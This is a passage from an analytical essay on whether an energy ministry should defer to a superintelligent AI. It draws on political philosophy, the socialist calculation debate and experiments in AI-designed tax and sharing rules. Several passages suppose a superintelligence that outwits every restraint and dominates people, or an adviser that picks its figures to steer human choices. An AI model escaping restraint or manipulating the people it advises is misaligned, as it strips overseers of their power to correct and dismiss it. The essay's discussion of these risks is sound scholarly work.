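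Work in the philosophy of religion also casts doubt on the comparison with parents. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, rejects Nicholas Hadsell's proposal that God has authority over people because he is their parent. Parents need authority to carry out their duties to their children, but Swan considers this the wrong model for God's relation to mature rational creatures. If the model fails for God, it is hard to see how it could work for a machine that people built. Luck uses parenting only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not claim that adults resemble children. But Gheaus's reason for permitting parental domination is the child's need for intimate care, which an energy ministry does not have. Managing the affairs of its officials for their own good would need a separate justification.

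### What the lost freedom is worth

Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Luck grants that people would lose freedom, and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate them. He doesn't claim that building one would be good. They differ on how much the loss of freedom matters when the ruler behaves well.

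The earlier calculation for the power stations can show what is at stake. It compared a gain G from following the system with a loss L if the recommendation went wrong, which happens with probability p. Let F be the value of the freedom that people give up. They lose it whether or not the decision turns out well, so the average result is (1 − p)G − pL − F, and following the system pays only when

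p < (G − F) / (G + L).

With a gain of €10 billion and a loss of €20 billion, the limit was about 33% without F. If people value the lost freedom at €4 billion, the limit falls to 20%. If they value it at €10 billion or more, even a system that never made a mistake would not be worth following.

How large F should be depends on why freedom matters. If people want freedom only as protection against bad rulers, p and L already account for that danger, and adding F would count it twice. They would then lose nothing under a perfectly reliable ruler. If they also value running their own affairs, some of F remains however reliable the ruler is. A reader might accept this second view only in part, since few people would let a famine continue to preserve their independence. But a republican can concede that welfare sometimes matters more than freedom and still insist on including F. The present generation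 also can't set F's value alone, because an irreversible handover would bind people who had no part in it.

When domination begins matters just as much for whether people should defer. On Sparrow's account, a superintelligence that can outwit every restraint dominates people as soon as it exists, whether it runs the grid or only gives advice about it. A ministry that rejected all the machine's recommendations would be no safer from its power. The ministry would already have lost F, so it might as well accept G. Sparrow's argument is therefore mainly a reason not to build such a machine, and it offers little guidance on whether to follow one that already exists.

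A republican can qualify this result, because domination comes in degrees. Handing over the grid would bring more choices under the machine's power and weaken the skills people would need to take back control if they ever had the chance. The case against letting a superintelligence decide is much stronger if people can still restrain it, because their freedom then depends on the terms they set.

### An adviser that people can dismiss

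Suppose that the third step of Sparrow's argument is false, and that the energy ministry can dismiss its superintelligent adviser. The ministry could then follow a hundred recommendations in a row without losing any freedom in Pettit's sense, since it could refuse the next one. Deference does not amount to domination as long as the ministry could refuse in practice as well as in law.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a workable standard for this. People need the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape a system's important objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements that govern it. They do not have to supervise every action or understand every component. A ministry that kept its own planners, wrote cancellation clauses into its contracts and had once overruled its AI adviser without causing blackouts would meet this standard.

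Persuasion may weaken that ability even when nobody takes it away. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers that help individuals reason about what they value. Lang's critic Matthieu Queloz worries that such an adviser could tell a user that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and that she would find this superhuman recall hard to resist. Lang replies that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. He argues that she would be right to take the same evidence seriously if it came from thirty close friends and relatives or from her own diaries.

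Lang is right that people don't lose freedom when good evidence changes their minds. His comparison works less well for the ministry. Thirty friends can contradict one another, and a woman can reread her diaries, but the ministry has only one adviser and cannot retrace most of that adviser's estimates. Lang's design also protects the user from outside influence by letting the adviser take information only from her. An energy adviser would need data from power companies, fuel suppliers and governments, many of which would have an interest in the answer. Lang supports letting the public contest the norms these advisers follow, and he puts preventing domination ahead of helping users achieve their aims.

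The people a ministry governs may not be free even if the ministry stays free. The villagers on the coast never had the power to dismiss the adviser. They are protected because the ministry must defend its plan in public, in terms they can challenge. If officials can say only that the system recommended the site, the villagers have no reasoning to contest, and the minister's power to reject the recommendation hardly helps them.

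## Whether a machine could know enough to direct an economy

The argument for deferring assumes that a superintelligence would know more than the people it guides. Economists have disputed a similar assumption since 1920, when the socialist calculation debate began over whether a central authority could use a country's resources sensibly without markets for land, factories and machines. Some arguments against planning depend on the limits of human minds, which a superintelligence would not share, but others would apply to any planner.

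### Missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine but lets people trade the consumer goods it hands out. He accepted that officials could learn what people want by watching these trades, such as regular swaps of one cigar for five cigarettes, and could adjust production. But nobody would buy or sell steel, coal or machinery, so these would have no prices, and officials would have no common unit for adding up the costs of different production methods.

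One of Mises's examples is close to the energy ministry's problem. A country can dam a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. Suppose the dam takes more cement and the mine more labour. Without prices, planners can list the tonnes and hours each project needs, but they can't tell which project costs more. Mises also admitted that money prices leave things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. He thought people could weigh such losses directly. The risk to the villages near the ministry's coastal site is partly a loss of this kind, so market prices alone wouldn't settle the ministry's choice.

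Part of Mises's case rests on the limits of the human mind. He wrote that no single mind, however cunning, could judge the importance of countless intermediate goods without some system of calculation. He allowed that officials might value a machine by calculating what people would lose without it, but he denied that they could turn the result into a money price. Mathematicians later developed a substitute, the shadow price, which is the amount by which a plan's result would improve if the planner had one more unit of a resource. If an extra tonne of copper would let the plan deliver 5 more megawatt-hours of electricity a year, the shadow price of copper is 5 megawatt-hours. A planner with shadow prices for cement, labour and everything else can compare the dam with the mine. In principle, a planner with accurate data and enough computing power could therefore make the comparison without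 a market.

### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in 1936. In his scheme, the state owns the enterprises, consumers buy what they like, and a Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs by trial and error. Suppose the board prices coal at 50 a tonne, and power stations ask for 120 million tonnes while the mines offer 100 million. The board raises the price until the two amounts match, without having to solve any equations. Managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. Abba Lerner, who became the best-known advocate of that last rule, commented on Lange's essay in *A Note on Socialist Economics* (1936).

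The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek objected that Lange's board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations, and asked what would stop managers from cheating, as Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. For example, a mine manager who wants an easy year has a reason to understate what his mine can produce. A superintelligence might be much better at catching him, but it would have to watch him closely.

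Lange promised in 1940 to reply to Hayek that autumn but took a quarter of a century, according to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. Kowalik thinks the most obvious explanation for Lange's near-silence on socialist theory in those years is that he was moving towards support for a mixed economy with fully working markets. The reply came in a short 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*. "So what's the trouble?" Lange asked, since a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, one that is slow, may overshoot, and enriches some people and impoverishes others before it reaches the right prices. But he admitted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that the computer's forecasts for consumer goods would still have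 to be confirmed in actual markets.

Computing capacity was a serious problem. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that, with the help of computers, a complete and fully checked plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years. Faster machines shorten that time, and a superintelligence might make it negligible. But in his reply, Lange addressed how to solve the equations and assumed that the planner already had the right numbers to put into them.

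### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already attacked that assumption. He argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant facts, though he granted that if one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Much of this knowledge is local, held by people on the spot and often hard to put into words. One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock that could cover a shortage, and a shipper knows which steamers will soon sail half empty. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as better engineering, and many are out of date within days.

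Reports to a central office also lose detail, because statistics lump together things that differ. The ministry's records may list forty transformers as working, while the technician who maintains them knows that three overheat on humid afternoons. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

That man still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and the best-known part of Hayek's essay explains how he finds out. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone discovers a new use for tin. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system that passes on only the information people need.

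The manufacturer who saves tin is responding to causes he can't see, and Hayek thought civilisation depends on people doing so. Someone who favours deference could therefore ask why following a superintelligence would be any worse. One difference is that when the price of tin rises, the manufacturer still uses his own local knowledge to decide whether to use less, switch to aluminium or pay more. Another is that in a competitive market nobody sets the price to make him do a particular thing, whereas an adviser could choose its figures for that purpose, as Asimov's Machines did.

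How much of Hayek's argument applies to a superintelligence depends on why knowledge is scattered. If the reason is that people can't write down what they know or send it quickly enough, sensors, recordings and systems that learn by watching skilled workers could gradually collect it. Hayek called it "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. But some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change, and so with creating information as much as with using it. For example, nobody knows exactly what a new type of battery will cost to make until a factory has made some. A superintelligence could estimate that cost better than anyone else, but it would still need the factory to check its estimate.

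### Project Cybersyn

Between 1971 and 1973, Chile built a working system for gathering such information. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many companies but had few people experienced in running them. The British management consultant Stafford Beer worked with Chilean engineers to connect state-run factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. The factories sent figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absenteeism. Software compared each new figure with its usual range and flagged any worrying change.

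The project's software neither set prices nor told factories what to make, so Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* claims too much when it treats the project as the arrival of the planning computer Lange had hoped for. A warning went first to the plant concerned, whose managers had a fixed time to solve the problem before the warning passed to the level above. People made the decisions at every level, so in the terms used for the energy ministry, Chile consulted its system without giving it authority.

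Cybersyn was most useful in October 1972, when a strike by lorry owners threatened supplies. Officials used the telex network to learn where goods were short and to direct the lorries still running. Fast messages contributed more to this success than computing did. The operations room was still a prototype when the coup of September 1973 ended the project, before anyone could establish whether it raised production. Inflation and shortages had meanwhile become severe, partly because of price controls and political conflict, which better factory data could not remove. Cybersyn is evidence that a central office can collect useful local facts quickly, but not that it could do without prices.

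### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI removes two obstacles to central control by turning local knowledge into transferable data and by letting the centre process more of that data at once. A shopkeeper used to know his customers' habits better than any distant executive could, but Walmart's head office may now know them better than he does because it has detailed sales data from its shops.

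Their model is about whether a headquarters or its local managers should own assets. In one example, a chain of cafés, a manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can put effort into the business as a whole. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so each side puts in only as much as its expected share of the gains justifies. Ownership affects those shares because it determines what each side could earn if they stopped working together. A manager who owns her ovens could keep trading alone, so she has more reason to learn about her customers.

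If her knowledge can't leave her head, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, because they are useless without her. The model then favours ownership by the manager, in line with Hayek's conclusion. If AI can transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own the ovens and the knowledge together, and the answer depends on four quantities:

- λ is the gain from coordination, the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the assets together.
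- α is what a manager can achieve alone, measured as the value of her extra effort when she works by herself, divided by its value when she works with headquarters.
- N is the number of assets, with one manager for each.
- K is the number of assets that headquarters can process when it makes its decisions.

Central ownership is more efficient, in the sense of producing a larger total surplus, if

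λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives under each arrangement. When managers own the assets, all N of them gain from working with headquarters, and each also has a fallback that grows with α. When headquarters owns everything, only K assets benefit from coordination, but the managers' incentives there are λ times as strong. The ratio (N + 1)/(N − 1), which is close to 1 when N is large, comes from using the Shapley value to share the surplus. This rule gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

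Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2, so that extra effort is worth a fifth as much when a manager works alone. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, the threshold is about 12, so coordination must make effort about twelve times as valuable. If it can process 50, the threshold falls to about 2.4. If it can process all 100, the threshold is about 1.2, so a gain of slightly more than 20% is enough. A more capable AI raises K, which favours the centre. Power stations fit this reasoning better than cafés, because a station that can't sell through the grid is worth little by itself (a low α), and stations have to match their output to one another's (a high λ).

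The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 5 and the threshold is 12, central ownership may still be better, perhaps because headquarters' own investments are especially valuable, so the threshold isn't the point at which local ownership becomes worse. The result is also less secure when K is small. If ten managers have very strong incentives and ninety have weak ones, the same total incentive may produce less than if all hundred shared it, because each additional hour of effort is usually harder than the last. This concern disappears when K equals N, because every manager's incentive rises.

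The model compares patterns of ownership within an economy and does not address obedience to an AI. The headquarters could be a private company whose directors use AI and overrule it at will. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm, although he leaves it to others to judge. Even if the model is right about café chains, the energy ministry would need a separate reason to follow its adviser.

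### Reasons to keep decisions local

Systems that learn from past data do worst where there is little of it. A grid might face a combination of ice, wind and failing equipment that appears in no record, and an experienced local engineer might handle it better than a distant machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in rare cases, but they expect it to shrink as AI systems collect more data and learn from fewer examples. The objection is weaker still against a superintelligence, which would by definition generalise better than the best engineer. But the objection still holds where the engineer notices something that no sensor records, such as an odd smell in a substation.

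Preferences raise a harder problem, because people may form them only by choosing. Lange observed in 1967 that the television industry created the demand for television sets. According to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, people's expectations shape an economy and shift when someone measures it or intervenes, so a planner has no fixed economy to model. For goods already on sale, a planner can deal with this by letting people keep choosing, as Lange's board does, and adjusting quickly to what they buy. For a new industry, even a perfect forecast would show only that people will want televisions if the planner builds the industry and something else if it doesn't. The planner would still have to decide which demand to create.

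Central ownership also weakens managers' incentives to invest, because it takes away what they could earn on their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but expect the gains from coordination to outweigh it as K rises. They also worry that people will have less reason to develop their own skills. That could damage the knowledge that made central control possible. Headquarters can copy what café managers know this year, but managers who only carry out instructions have little reason to keep learning about their customers, and the copy will go out of date. Headquarters could pay them to report what they see, but it would have to check that the reports are honest, which was Hayek's complaint about Lange's board. It could instead rely on sensors and sales data, but it would lose whatever these miss.

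Communication delay is a firmer limit, because not even a superintelligence could send a signal faster than light. A rover on Mars has to steer around a rock without waiting for instructions from Earth. On a power grid, protective equipment has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. But a central planner can still write the rules that such equipment follows. Delay is therefore a good reason to carry out some decisions locally, but not to let each district choose its own power stations, since that choice takes years anyway.

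An economy run entirely by machines might also divide its decisions among many AIs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this could happen because contracts between machines, like contracts between people, can't cover every eventuality. They also cite contrary evidence from 2025 studies in which a single AI agent often did at least as well as a group. Those studies tested language models on tasks such as search, so they are weak evidence about running an economy. Efficiency aside, a ministry that can consult several independent systems can compare their advice and threaten to replace one with another. It loses most of that benefit if the systems share the same training and make the same mistakes.

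Goldfarb argues that AI could instead decentralize control. In many franchises, headquarters holds the knowledge that is hard to write down, about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner follows a manual. If AI can transfer that knowledge too, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He adds that AI has spread quickly so far, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months of launch.

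Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they argue that the centre keeps its advantage where assets depend heavily on one another. Both sides could be right about different industries, since a restaurant can leave its chain more easily than a power station can leave the grid. Goldfarb's argument also depends on many people having access to powerful AI, as he acknowledges, so it would fail if one company or government controlled the only superintelligence. He also recognises that wide access could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier to produce.

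Hayek had similarly described the choice as one between bringing everyone's knowledge to a central authority and giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI could make both much easier. If it does, greater capability is not by itself a reason to choose planning over markets, because a superintelligence that could direct every factory could instead advise the managers.

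### Evidence from shops and company sizes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report early evidence that decisions are moving from local managers to company headquarters. In the 1980s the biscuit company Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers rather than shop managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

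They also cite figures for whole industries. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share held by the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Other studies find that firms investing heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, and that large software investments predict later gains in market share.

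The two company histories support the claim most directly, because they show managers losing control over decisions they used to make. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose them as striking cases, and two companies can't show how common the change is. The industry figures cover far more firms but don't measure who makes the decisions. A company can double its market share and still let its branches decide what to sell. Mergers, cheap finance and weak competition policy could also have made companies larger, and nearly all of the growth happened before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the evidence is consistent with their theory, and they warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

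Their only example of an AI in charge is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop in 2025. The model failed to make a profit and made some very bad choices. Later models are much more capable, so the failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Mises would have had a different objection to the Walmart example. He argued that state-owned firms could keep sensible accounts only because they operated within a market economy, where they could see what materials cost and copy improvements from private rivals. Walmart also operates within a market. It plans its own shops in detail, but it pays market prices for goods, labour and land, and customers who dislike its choices can go elsewhere. A planner for the whole economy would have no surrounding market to supply prices, so it would have to work them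 out itself. Walmart's success doesn't show that this is possible.

### Whose aims the plan serves

If a superintelligence could gather the facts, compute the plan and revise it as conditions changed, planning an economy would be feasible, and the claim that the machine knows more would be much stronger than it was for Lange's computer. But the machine would still need a goal. Lange wrote that planners must first set up an objective function, a formula for what the plan should maximise, and suggested the growth of national income over some period. The computer science paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* takes a list of required outputs as given and sets aside how to choose it.

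The choice of goal affects even calculations that look technical. Suppose the ministry has one spare tonne of copper, which would deliver 5 megawatt-hours a year in a power line to the cities or 3 in a line to the coastal villages. If the plan maximises total electricity, the copper goes to the cities and its shadow price is 5. If the plan counts each megawatt-hour for the villagers double, because they bear the risk from the reactors, the village line scores 6 and gets the copper. Both plans use the same engineering facts, and each is correct for its goal.

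A planner with excellent information can also pursue a terrible goal. Acemoglu gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. A more capable planning machine would have helped him find and take the remaining grain.

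## Experiments in which an AI designed tax and sharing rules

In 2022 two research teams published experiments that took opposite approaches to choosing what a plan should maximise. One team set a goal and had an AI search for the taxes that best served it. The other had an AI search for a sharing rule that people would vote for. Both experiments used small neural networks in simple games, so they are only indirect evidence about following a superintelligence.

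### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a simulated planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the workers share the revenue equally.

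The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labour, while the planner's reward is the researchers' measure of welfare across the whole economy. Learning at both levels is unstable because every change in taxes changes which actions bring a worker the most reward. Workers who face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes for 50 million steps, then exposed them to largely random taxes, and gradually let the planner set its own rates.

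The less skilled workers became gatherers and the most skilled became builders, although nobody had programmed them to specialise. High earners also learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets.

The researchers tried two goals for the planner. One was the sum of the workers' rewards, with more weight on those who earned little. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If four workers earn 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins without taxes, equality is 0.4 and the total is 100, which gives a score of 40. If a tax shrinks the total to 80 but leaves the workers with 14, 14, 14 and 38, equality rises to 0.7 and the score to 56, even though the economy is smaller. If a tax left each worker with 12 coins, equality would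 be 1, but the total would be only 48, and so would the score. The researchers set this trade-off between equality and income when they chose the formula, and training the planner does not change it.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It sets the tax on an extra coin of income at

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is the weight that society gives to extra money for people above that income, and a is larger when the number of earners drops quickly above it. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of each coin. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%. The researchers estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the simulated incomes, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3.

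The main reason they give is that the formula treats each worker's response as independent. In the simulation, when the tax on the best builder's income rose, the builder bought less wood and stone. Prices then fell, and the poorest workers lost income, although they earned far too little to pay that tax.

The researchers gave the formula an advantage by searching for the elasticity that worked best for it in each scenario. In a simpler economy, where each of 100 workers makes a single decision, the AI planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, it beat the formula by more than 8% on the weighted sum of rewards and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, it led by 2% and 8.6% on the same measures. Tests at only two sizes of toy economy are not enough to show what would happen with millions of taxpayers.

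In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the brackets either side of them. Zheng and colleagues admit that they can't explain such schedules intuitively. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of both 2022 teams, describes the rates as above 50% at every income and up to 80% for low earners, which voters would be unlikely to accept. That description hardly fits the four-worker pattern, though the schedules varied between scenarios. A finance minister would struggle to defend either schedule in parliament if her only argument was that it had scored well in a simulation.

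*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in the ways the model allows. Simulated workers could move income between years, but they couldn't hide it, emigrate or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), another paper on the AI Economist, also declines to endorse its learned policies for policymaking.

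### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player then decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how it was divided among the players. The researchers did not give their AI system a formula for a good distribution.

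Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and three poor players contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers began with three ways to divide it:

- A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone 4.4 coins. A player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, so it pays to contribute nothing, and contributions fell as the rounds went on.
- A libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%, so the rich player gets 8 coins and the others 3.2 each. People learned to contribute more, but the initial inequality remained.
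- A liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. The rich player gets about 2.5 coins and the others about 5 each. She loses half of what she put in, and rich players in unequal groups did not learn to contribute more.

Training the system on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games to train neural networks that imitated human players. In the pilots, people's votes depended mostly on how much they received relative to their starting coins, so the researchers used that ratio to simulate votes between two rules. The system then adjusted its own rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had done best in a tournament between simulated rules. New groups of people played under the resulting rule, and the researchers used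 data from those games to improve the imitations and train the system again.

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
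|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule that an AI learned from simulated players who only maximised their own earnings | 57% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave too little reward to poor players who contributed a large share of their few coins. The researchers tested the referees at only one level of inequality, where the poor players received 4 coins.

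The AI's rule won most narrowly against the liberal egalitarian one, and that result also varied most with how unequally the players started. When all four players started with the same amount, 64.5% preferred the AI's rule. Under the most unequal conditions, 47.4% did, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. So the AI found a rule that people preferred overall to several serious alternatives, but it had no reliable advantage over the best of them when inequality was greatest.

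Voting gave this experiment a check that the AI Economist lacked, because a sharing rule that people disliked would have lost the vote. If Zheng and colleagues had chosen a goal that nobody wanted, their planner would have kept improving its score and nothing in the simulation would have revealed the mistake. Koster and colleagues still decided who voted, which rules were on offer and that every vote counted equally. Their model of voting also favoured the poor, because an extra coin adds half to a poor player's starting 2 coins but only a tenth to the rich player's 10.

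### Who was outvoted

Because each group of four had one rich player, a rule could win 75% of the votes even if every rich player opposed it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", and suggest building protection for minorities into what the system maximises, much as many countries protect minorities in law. They think the problem is less serious in their game because the outnumbered player was the advantaged one.

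In unequal groups, the rule that an AI learned from purely self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the three poor players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the rule lost to the human-trained one even in the most unequal groups. The majority therefore had a reason to treat the rich player well, but only because it needed her coins. The villagers near the energy ministry's coastal site have nothing to withhold that the cities would miss. If the cities outvote them on where the reactors go, a system that maximises votes could leave them with all the risk.

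These votes are also weak evidence of what a country would accept. The players were volunteers from Britain and America, recruited online, who earned up to £8 for a game of less than half an hour. The researchers assigned the starting coins at random, so nobody could claim to have earned a larger share, as well-paid taxpayers often do. Players spent ten rounds playing under each rule, whereas voters usually have to judge a tax reform from a description. The players also didn't know whether a person or a machine had set the rule, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a human referee if they had known.

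### Later experiments with human players

Tacchetti and colleagues later reduced the influence of the researchers' own ideas with a method called HCMD-zero, which begins with a random sharing rule. People play under two copies of the rule and vote for one. Chance differences between the games make some outcomes more popular than others, and the system uses the votes to train a slightly better rule for the next group. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed alternatives.

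Other experiments also used human players, but researchers again chose the goals. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which players should form or break connections. Groups that it guided ended with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, against 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise players' total return in a game about sustaining a common resource. Unlike the AI Economist, these planners influenced real people, but a group can score well on cooperation and total return while some of its members resent the arrangement.

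### Language models as citizens and tax-setters

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers with a small language model. Each worker had a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and an income based on American census data. Another copy of the model set the tax rates. With seven tax brackets, the model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current American rates, while a Saez schedule raised it by 114%, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez's approach. The researchers found that Saez schedule by searching around the model's proposal, so the model did supply a useful starting point.

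In one version of the simulation, the workers elected their tax-setter. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, report a clearer success. Their language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months and eventually scored higher on equality times productivity than Saez's formula, American federal rates or an economy without taxes. However, the economy without taxes had low productivity in this simulation, while in Gather-Trade-Build it always had the highest. The two simulations therefore give opposite predictions of how abolishing income tax would affect output, and neither team tested its prediction on real taxpayers.

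How well language models imitate people is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes simulated publics as "what-if" laboratories for testing policies, though it cites evidence that their decisions change with the wording of the prompt. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of language models can reproduce a human group's level of cooperation while understating how much its members differ. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a similar finding for surveys, in which artificial answers matched the averages but varied too little.

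Too little variation among simulated households matters most when someone wants to know how many people will object. Suppose the ministry plans to add €50 a year to electricity bills, and households would tolerate €60 on average. If their limits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €40, about 40% of households would find the increase too high. If simulated households have the same average but a standard deviation of only €10, about 16% would, so the simulation would miss more than half of the opposition.

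Better models may not simulate people more accurately. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which more capable models behaved more predictably, and some studies in which simulated players were more altruistic than people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that part of the problem is the later stages of training, which can push a model's answers away from those of real populations. One model predicted that most participants would get all ten questions on a test right. Researchers would need to check even a superintelligence's predictions against real people, and they have started doing this for current models. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) compares simulated players with the records of 250 games that people played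 under 40 different designs.

### From a popular rule to a binding one

Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government". They present their method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives would then carry out. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training a system on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. For example, the villagers might change the minds of people in the cities at a public hearing, but a system that only counts votes would not take their arguments into account.

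People may also behave differently once they know that a system is learning from them. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could try to sway the final rule. The players in the 2022 experiment had little reason to do so, but the power companies supplying the ministry's data would have plenty of reason to try.

Even an honest vote in the game authorised very little, because it only affected which rule a group would play under for four more rounds before everyone collected their money and left. Someone who votes for a rule in that setting hasn't agreed to obey it for years, or to obey whatever rule the system designs next. The method also depends on people being free to reject rules, since it learns what they want from the ones they reject. The ministry could use it to draft a scheme for compensating the villages and then put the draft to parliament. If a law instead bound the country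 in advance to whatever the system produced, the votes would no longer decide anything, and people would have less reason to vote carefully.

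## AI in energy: running equipment and choosing a national plan

In the tax and sharing experiments, an AI's decisions affected simulated workers or a few pounds of prize money. Google has let an AI control the cooling systems of its data centres. The servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove the heat also use electricity.

### From recommendations to direct control

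At first the AI only made recommendations. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe how they trained neural networks on past temperatures, power, pump speeds and other readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy after a change in settings. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject changes that would breach operating limits.

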